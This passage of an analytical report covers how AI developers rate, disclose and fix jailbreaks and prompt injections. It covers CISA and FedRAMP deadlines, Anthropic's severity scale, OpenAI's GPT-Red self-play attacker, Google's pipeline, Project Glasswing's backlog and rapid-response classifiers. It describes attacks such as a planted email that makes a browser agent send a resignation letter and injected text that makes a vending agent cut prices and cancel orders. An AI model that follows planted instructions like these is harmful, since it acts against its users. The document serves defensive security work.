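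Under these rules, a provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. If the same assumption were applied to CISA's table, the deadline for a flaw like the one in Langflow, before any known attacks, would move from 14 days to three on an exposed server and from the next upgrade to 60 days on an internal one. For the actual Langflow flaw, CISA's assessment would probably count as evidence that the attack was not automatable. The assumption seems reasonable, because wrongly judging an attack "not automatable" could leave a dangerous flaw open for months.

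FedRAMP also sets a broader test than public exposure. A provider has to consider whether a flaw is reachable over the internet, which can be true even when strangers can't connect to the machine. For example, an outsider can't log in to the email assistant described earlier but can send it text to read.

FedRAMP's deadlines range from 192 days for the least serious flaws to 12 hours for the most serious, according to Anecdotes' *FedRAMP VDR &amp; VER*. The 12-hour limit applies to high-impact flaws that attackers can reach over the internet and are likely to exploit, in the services with the strictest requirements. FedRAMP describes these as maximum times and expects providers to be much faster.

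In return, providers get more freedom in how they respond. A mitigation can change the answers that determine a deadline. For example, if a provider blocks the route from the internet to a vulnerable component, the flaw is no longer internet-reachable and may not need a full repair. This is sensible because blocking a route often takes hours, while a tested repair takes weeks. Providers should still repair flaws in the KEV catalogue by CISA's dates unless they have a valid technical reason not to.

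This freedom depends on honest assessments. A provider under pressure can persuade itself that a flaw is unlikely to be exploitable and so doesn't need an urgent fix. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that providers who do this recklessly or deliberately will damage their certification. But a wrong assessment will often come to light only after someone has broken in.

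### Rating a jailbreak

Nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was. The following month, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale uses four axes to rate jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

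| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Experts get much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
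| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's answers would help someone hack, and it is high if even expert hackers would benefit. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could be trivial to use and still give an attacker nothing useful. Capability gain is lower if the model produces fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

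The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further assessment, however easy or well known it is. In examples described by IT Brief New Zealand, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, while a request that gets a SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

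Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. One is that a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Another is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. Considering combinations partly addresses Securin's objection to CISA's table, although it relies on the assessor noticing them.

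A jailbreak's severity rating can depend heavily on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a small component that an enormous number of programs used to keep records of their activity. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe, assuming no other tool could have found it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

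This is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means the rating of an unfixed jailbreak can fall as other companies' models improve. If several developers rate their jailbreaks this way, each can cite the others' models as tools that attackers already have. Anthropic itself argued in the Fable 5 dispute that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The argument may well have been correct in that case, but Anthropic went on to draft a scale on which it counts heavily.

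The discoverability score is also questionable. A jailbreak can score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. But independent researchers now often report the same software bug within a day of each other, so a developer shouldn't assume the jailbreak will stay secret for long. It would be safer to base the score on how easily someone else could find the technique, without relying on the reporter's discretion.

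Anthropic promises immediate mitigation only for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and its example is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Most jailbreaks that are dangerous would be much less severe. The deadline is counted from when the severity is confirmed, which can be slow because the assessor has to test what other tools can do. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence in the Fable 5 dispute, but they had no agreed severity scale then, and a shared one should help.

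Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to adopt it. Their main worry is that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, usually by criteria outsiders can't see. A company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to underrate a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and requiring a developer that overrules the expert to include the case in published statistics. They also want similar scales for other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons.

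0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives another way to rate a jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of tested AI companies that the jailbreak affects counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models counts for 15%. The number of subjects it works on and the danger of the answers count for 30% each. A jailbreak with full marks for subjects and danger that affects one company out of five and one model out of ten would score 6.65. If it worked on every model, it would score 10. Anthropic's calculation doesn't include the number of affected companies, so the two methods could easily rank the same jailbreaks differently. As of late November 2026, Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft.

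### Flaws that neither system covers

CISA's deadlines depend on CVE numbers. A jailbreak normally has no number, so it can't enter the KEV catalogue, and CISA publishes no ratings for it. Some flaws in AI products do get numbers, as the Langflow bug did. Microsoft also assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant that let a crafted email extract a company's data. A number is easier to assign when a particular product needs a particular fix. It is much less clear what the number should refer to when a new way of phrasing requests works on several companies' models.

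Giving every jailbreak a number wouldn't help much. The directive tells agencies how soon to deal with a flaw on their systems, but an agency can't repair a model that runs on the developer's servers, though it could restrict the model or stop using it. FedRAMP's rules bind the provider and require it to evaluate the vulnerabilities it detects. A provider could count a prompt injection in a certified assistant as one of these, but it would have to decide for itself how to rate it.

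If the hypothetical email assistant's prompt injection flaw had a CVE number, CISA's questions about it would be fairly easy to answer. The assistant is exposed because anyone can email it. The attack is automatable because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw yet. The deadline would be three days if the impact is total and 14 days if it is partial.

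Choosing between partial and total impact is harder. Under CERT/CC's definition, an attack with only a low chance of gaining total control has partial impact. An injection that works 2% of the time would therefore get a 14-day deadline, even if each success gives the attacker everything in the inbox. That rating makes sense when an attacker has one target and one chance, but much less sense when the attacker can email everyone who uses the assistant.

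The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale doesn't fit this flaw either. It measures how much a model helps someone who wants to hack, and the person who sends the email isn't asking the model for that help. The leaked contracts could be extremely valuable, but the leak wouldn't count as a capability gain on the scale. A developer has to decide how urgent such a flaw is without either system. CISA's questions are probably the better starting point, as long as the developer counts the expected number of victims as well as the success rate of a single attempt.

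### European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets precise deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, but not for fixing or mitigating them. It covers software and connected devices sold in Europe. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation of a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

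The Act's main duties begin in December 2027 and include fixing vulnerabilities "without delay". Manufacturers must also release security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. This makes it harder to justify holding a finished security fix for the next big release. The Act mainly concerns products that customers buy or install, so it would probably apply to a desktop assistant but not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

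The EU's AI Act follows a similar pattern for the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets specific reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A serious incident generally means that harm has already happened, so if a researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak before anyone has misused it, the developer would normally have no incident to report and no deadline for a fix.

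### Reports that go nowhere

All of these deadlines start after someone responsible has learned of the flaw, and jailbreaks can be surprisingly hard to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting other security flaws.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The exposure window for that jailbreak was open the whole time, but a developer that counts its deadline from confirmation could truthfully say that the countdown had never started.

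Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, since fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no acknowledgement, no way to track a report and nowhere to describe the method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute that fixes have to be slow, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if lasting fixes do take a long time, that seems a reason for Google to hear about jailbreaks earlier.

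Developers may have a legal reason to avoid learning about dangers, since a record of a report could later help someone suing the company to show that it was negligent. Researchers face legal uncertainty too, because testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use. Bounty programmes for chemical and biological risks, where they exist, require participants to be accepted first and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so that company's deadline for fixing it may not start.

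Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is considerably better. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking. Anthropic also says it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before anyone reads a report.

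Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. It would give developers a limited time to fix a jailbreak before the researcher could publish, and it would release figures on how long each one took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has both professional experience of the problem and a stake in how it is solved. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes between software companies since 1988, but developers don't have to take part.

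## Automated testing that feeds directly into fixes

A developer can look for flaws by attacking its own system, which security engineers call red teaming, instead of waiting for outsiders to report them. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another AI model, does much of this work. It writes attacks, tries them on the target and keeps the ones that succeed. Several AI developers now use those attacks directly to develop fixes. The main benefit comes at the start of the exposure window, before anyone has reported the flaw to the developer.

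### The Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a security update to that agent, prompted by a new class of prompt injection that its own automated attacker had found. The process has six steps:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to write prompt injections, using reinforcement learning. This is training by trial and error, in which the model gets a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well.
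2. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, usually several times, before it commits to a final version.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. This is adversarial training.
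6. Engineers use the same records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the agent's standing instructions.

The record in step 3 gives OpenAI an advantage over real attackers because it includes the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users. When an attack fails, the reasoning can show whether the agent noticed the planted instruction and dismissed it or never reached it. Reinforcement learning suits the problem because the harmful tasks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and it's often clear only at the end whether the attack succeeded.

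In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the planted email, treats its instructions as genuine, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before or after the update, or say how many attacks it had found. It also left out the time from discovery to release, the most useful figure for comparing an immediate fix with a scheduled one. Without that figure, outsiders can't check the speed of what OpenAI calls a "rapid response loop". Atlas launched in October, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, so if OpenAI found the attack after the launch, the fix took about two months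 at most and may have taken a few days.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger attacker. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power to train the attacker as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

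GPT-Red, the attacker, and a group of defender models train against each other in a method called self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the defender leak a password. It tests draft attacks on the defender and submits the best one. If the attack changes something that a real attacker couldn't reach, it scores zero. Otherwise the defender carries on with the task, and GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it has little to gain from refusing everything.

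As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained through this self-play improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn. Using many defenders was also important, because in early runs with only one, the attacker often converged on a narrow set of attacks and stopped exploring.

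OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the human competitors. The ability to test drafts on the target seems to explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 with no special training did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts first.

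An early version of GPT-Red also found a new type of attack, in which the planted text imitates the target model's reasoning and the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Other researchers found the same attack independently at about the same time. This is only one case, but it suggests rediscovery happens with prompt injections as well as ordinary bugs.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it had used attacks from weaker versions to train each new model since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to and including GPT-5.5, and the training that countered it arrived with the next model. OpenAI retrained Atlas while the product was already in use, but the lasting fixes from GPT-Red mostly follow the model release schedule. Until a new model is released, users depend on the safeguards around the current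 one, which the tests did not include.

OpenAI's headline result is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, failed the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as its best model of four months earlier. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat and tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6's results vary enormously with the test, and this one doesn't measure the email assistant's problem, where the instructions arrive in somebody else's message.

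| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in one broad set of tests | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the copy of the competition | Under 4% |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | About 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, scenarios and types of task kept out of training | 11% to 50%, depending on the set |

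The figure for the strongest attacks comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, which adds that more than 90% of them had worked on an older GPT-5 model, so the improvement is large. Wallace and colleagues also made the test harder than necessary by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. Some of the remaining failures may be marking errors. Still, the same model fails once in 2,000 attacks on one test and perhaps half the time on another, so a single headline figure is weak evidence of how safe a particular product is.

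A model can also look safer because it refuses more or does less. OpenAI checked for this and found that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests.

GPT-Red's attacks also work on live products. An AI agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, but fixing them took longer than finding them, even with a cooperative developer and only one machine. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published the results.

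Nolan quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who said of the Atlas loop that automated testing can catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". GPT-Red has since found failures that were not obvious, so automated testing can catch more than he suggested. But he still seems right about the underlying dynamic. He wanted clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it may follow, and training on attacks doesn't provide those.

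### Google and Microsoft

Google has a similar process. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), said in May 2025 that it had built an automated attacker for its Gemini models partly because searching for attacks by hand was slow and inefficient. When an attack succeeds, the laboratory trains the model to ignore similar ones, according to SecurityWeek.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives the fullest description of this process, covering products such as Gmail and Google Docs. Google collects attacks in one catalogue from human testers, automated testers, a reward programme for outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, classify it and assign it to someone to deal with. Software then writes many variations of the attack. Google uses some to retrain its defences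 and keeps the rest for testing. In the meantime, engineers can block an urgent attack by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Finally, Google simulates attacks on its products with and without the new defence to measure its effect.

Unlike OpenAI's account of Atlas, this one covers attacks from every source and assigns each an owner. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but, like OpenAI, gives no success rates or times from discovery to fix.

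Microsoft has mostly described tools for its customers. The company says its AI Red Teaming Agent tests models and agents with more than 20 attack strategies (Microsoft, 2025). Thigpen (2025), a Microsoft product manager, advises using such tools to find possible risks and human experts to analyse them. Microsoft's own testers reached a similar view after attacking more than 100 AI products. Udinmwen reports in *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products* that the testers recommended "break-fix" cycles, in which a team finds flaws, fixes them and tests again.

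Microsoft has since tried to automate the whole cycle for companies' computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes "red" agents that look for ways in, "blue" agents that decide which findings matter, and "green" agents that make repairs. In May 2026, Google released a product with the same three roles.

### Anthropic's advice to organisations

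Most organisations don't train models, but they run a lot of software and increasingly build AI products from it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) advises these organisations' security teams. It predicts that within two years AI models will find vast numbers of bugs that have gone unnoticed, possibly for years, and combine them into working exploits.

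The central recommendation is that organisations scan their own code with the same kind of model an attacker would use, before the attacker does. They should run the model in isolation, check its findings, and send confirmed ones into their existing process for handling flaws. Anthropic suggests starting with code that reads untrusted input or decides who may log in, and including old code whose developers have left. It also advises scanning one internet-facing service first to learn what a broader programme would cost.

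The model can then draft the repair. Checking that a proposed fix is correct takes an engineer less time than understanding the bug and writing a fix. If the finding includes a working attack, the model can run it against the repaired program to confirm that the attack now fails. This test doesn't show that the repair is harmless elsewhere, and Anthropic still wants a person to review the repair.

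For flaws in other companies' software, Anthropic recommends treating anything that is in the KEV catalogue and reachable from a network as an emergency. It advises organisations to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and to deal with other flaws within days. It also advises them to automate installation and restarts wherever they can accept the risk that an update causes an outage, because "delay is now the primary risk". Anthropic considers a two-week approval process for urgent patches a security risk in itself, and wants organisations to decide in advance who can authorise an emergency change.

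The 24-hour rule can start the clock too late, because a defender learns that an exploit exists only when someone publishes it or gets caught using it, and by then others may have had one privately for a while. Mythos Preview needed less than an hour to write its first Firefox exploit from a patch. For an internet-facing flaw that gives an attacker a lot of control, it would be safer to start the 24 hours when the patch comes out.

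Anthropic sells the models it recommends for this work, so its advice calls for some caution. But much of it is standard practice with shorter deadlines. OpenAI gives similar advice but recommends a slower pace. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI suggests starting with read-only scans, expanding automation gradually, and keeping people in charge of high-impact decisions.

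### What a finding is good for

Developers recommend combining testing and fixing because a successful attack shows the repair team exactly what to fix and then becomes a regression test, a check that a change has not broken something that worked before. This is simple for a code flaw. The team keeps the program that demonstrated the bug and runs it on every new version, and the test fails if someone reintroduces the bug.

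A regression test for a model's behaviour needs more care. The team has to run each saved attack many times and compare success rates, since one refusal proves very little. It also has to keep some attacks out of training. A model that has trained on a particular email may resist that email and still fall for a reworded version, so the original attack would make the fix look better than it is. This is why Google divides its variations between training and testing, and why OpenAI kept its strongest attacks for the test. (Whether trained-in resistance survives an attacker who adapts to it is a separate and harder matter.)

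The arrangement works best when one organisation can both find and fix the vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier.

### More findings than anyone can fix

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Besides helping about 50 partners check their own code, Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The May figures below for reports and patches come from a post on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

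| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the candidates as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that the model produced, before anyone had checked them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%.

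Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, patching the flaws already reported would take almost four years, even if no new reports arrived. Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

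In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw privately, Anthropic had probably missed patches released without a public notice, and the people who fix such flaws were overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies to flaws reported by May, because their 90 days have passed. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, around 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Undercounting may account for some of these, but overload is probably the main reason.

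Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. The comparison is rough because these flaws may have been easier to fix. But the companies also had their own engineers, who had the authority to change the code without going through volunteers. For a developer planning automated tests, the number of people available to check and repair flaws may matter more than the quality of the tester.

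Security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic reasonably withholds those details to keep attackers from exploiting flaws that are still open, but this means outsiders can check only a small part of the work.

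In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard's count of 421 patched flaws with Anthropic's own detailed ledger, which listed only 202. Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, which is too many for the rating to help anyone decide what to fix first. The maintainers agreed that only 51.3% were high or critical.

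Garrity also found 18 flaws that the maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the delay only wasted some effort, but it would be much worse if an attacker found the flaw in the meantime. Each flaw in a backlog remains exposed until it is fixed, and a developer that has known about one for months will have a harder time explaining why nobody fixed it.

### Attacks the tester misses

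An automated tester can produce a great many attacks that are really the same attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated testers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

Repetition in test results can make the resulting fix worse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith was the better tester by the usual measure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

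He and colleagues then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions against three kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets more reward by repeating the trick than by looking for another. Both programs had features to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could score well on its own measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

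The test used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The two percentages represent 19 and 11 successful attacks, and a gap of eight could be partly luck. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups that He and colleagues tried, so the effect is probably real for small models.

Their own system, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks into reusable strategies and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. An attacker that kept revising its injections, for about 250 tries per task, still beat the resulting agents on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. After retraining, the small model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. OpenAI's use of many defenders also addresses the problem of repetitive attacks, and Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse. Even when a product has survived thousands of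 attacks, it is worth asking how many different strategies they used.

A developer's rules also limit what its tester can try. GPT-Red may change only one tool's response, or one set of ordinary files, in each attack. This is a sensible model of most attackers, but it excludes anyone who can plant text in several places. OpenAI also gave GPT-Red less training on long conversations, instructions hidden in images, and jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find whole kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

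### Developers marking their own work

OpenAI built both GPT-Red and the model it attacked, chose most of the tests and published the results. It keeps GPT-Red private because releasing it would give attackers a powerful tool. This is probably the right decision, but it means nobody outside the company can repeat the test behind the 0.05% figure. Public tests are a weak substitute because OpenAI's latest models already score close to the maximum on the common ones.

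A developer that decides when a flaw counts as fixed has an obvious reason to choose a test that its fix passes, particularly when a release date is near. None of this suggests that the published figures are false, and they include some unflattering results, such as the high failure rates on tasks kept out of training.

Some outside testing exists. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance Microsoft announced in July 2026 with universities, researchers and regional experts to test advanced AI systems. OpenAI is bringing in outside researchers to attack its systems. In October the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can break leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants choose their own attacks,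 so a developer can't tune its fix to them beforehand. But contests aren't timed to developers' fixes, so a developer with an urgent fix ready will usually have only its own tests to rely on.

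## The kinds of fix and how long each takes

Once the developer of the hypothetical email assistant has confirmed that hidden text can make the assistant forward contracts, it could turn off email sending within minutes and block the reported message that afternoon. It could also retrain a classifier within the week and release a retrained model a few months later. The quick fixes tend to take something away from users or to stop only the attack the researcher reported. But a developer can often apply a crude fix today and schedule a better one, so it rarely has to choose between fixing everything now and leaving everything for later.

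The times below are rough estimates, counted from when the flaw is confirmed. All rows but the last apply to products that run on the developer's own servers. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request.

| Fix | Usual time | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature or withhold a model | Minutes to hours | The flaw itself, which comes back with the feature | Users lose the feature or wait for the model |
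| Change instructions or permissions | Hours to days | Reworded attacks (instructions) or any harmful action still allowed (permissions) | The product does less |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Attacks that look different | False refusals |
| Retrain a safety classifier | Days | New kinds of attack | False refusals |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | A lower success rate, but not zero | Broad testing |
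| Change the product's code | A day to several months | Other routes to the same harm | Engineers' time and sometimes a lost function |
| Wait for customers to install an update | Weeks, or forever | Everyone who hasn't updated | Customers' time |

### Switching off and withholding

Switching off a feature is fast because nobody has to understand the flaw first. Sometimes the developer never switches it back on. Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, had a flaw that let attackers smuggle data out through links in its answers. Amazon stopped displaying the links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). This slightly inconvenienced users but closed that route however attackers phrased their injections. A developer can also restore an earlier version of a whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

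A developer can hold back a model that isn't out yet. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

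Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January. This decision is separate from the release pause, though Johnson's article conflates the two. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes them and points out that all of Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. The training delay has a provisional end date, but the release pause will last until the classifiers are good enough, and Anthropic hasn't said when that will be.

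Withholding a model keeps its flaws away from the public but doesn't fix the models people already use. It may even delay some fixes, since lasting changes to a model's behaviour often arrive with the next model. Amodei described the delays as costly, and Rojas notes that many of Anthropic's business customers plan around its releases. Still, withholding a model before launch is much easier than withdrawing it after customers have built products on it.

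### Instructions, permissions and filters

A developer can rewrite a model's standing instructions in minutes, and testing the new wording may take a day. For example, the developer could tell the email assistant never to follow requests in emails to forward documents. But a better-worded attack may still override that instruction.

Changing permissions takes longer because someone has to work out which legitimate tasks will break. The new limit holds however the attacker words the email, but the attacker can still exploit any actions that remain permitted. If the assistant can no longer send mail but can still create calendar invitations, an attacker may be able to get the assistant to put the contents of a contract into an invitation.

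A filter checks text on its way into or out of the model. The simplest kind looks for a pattern of characters, and an engineer can write one from a single reported attack in about an hour. It's a sensible stopgap when a particular attack is spreading, but an attacker can easily evade it by translating the request or misspelling a few words. A safety classifier should do better because it learns from examples what attacks have in common, but the developer may have only one or two examples of a new attack to train it on.

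### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. People had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues looked for a way to recover quickly instead of a defence that never fails.

The experiment used six known jailbreak methods, each representing a determined attacker with a new technique. The targets were three language models (GPT-4o and two smaller open models), each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each method, the defender saw a small number of successful jailbreaks, in some runs just one.

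The defender then used another language model to generate more examples, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation. This model summarised the strategy behind a jailbreak and wrote new jailbreaks in the same style with different harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per method. Some of the variants were poor copies of the original.

Five defences used the resulting collection, together with harmless requests:

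| Defence | How it uses the examples |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter | A language model writes character patterns that match the jailbreaks, and the system blocks any request that fits one |
| Retrained classifier | The classifier trains further on the jailbreaks, their variants and harmless requests |
| Similarity model | A simple statistical model learns to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests by numerical summaries of their meaning |
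| Examples in view | The classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks before it judges a request |
| Added reminder | The system attaches a sentence to each request, written to neutralise similar jailbreaks |

Peng and colleagues tested the defences on new attacks that used the same methods, and on altered versions of those methods that the defender had never seen. The retrained classifier did best. After one example of each method, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. With cuts of that size, an attack that had worked half the time would work about once in 500 tries in its familiar form and about 16 times in 500 in its altered form.

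The pattern filter also did well on familiar attacks, with more than a 15-fold reduction after one example, but it did much worse when the attacks changed. A developer could reasonably use a pattern filter on the first day and replace it with a retrained classifier a few days later.

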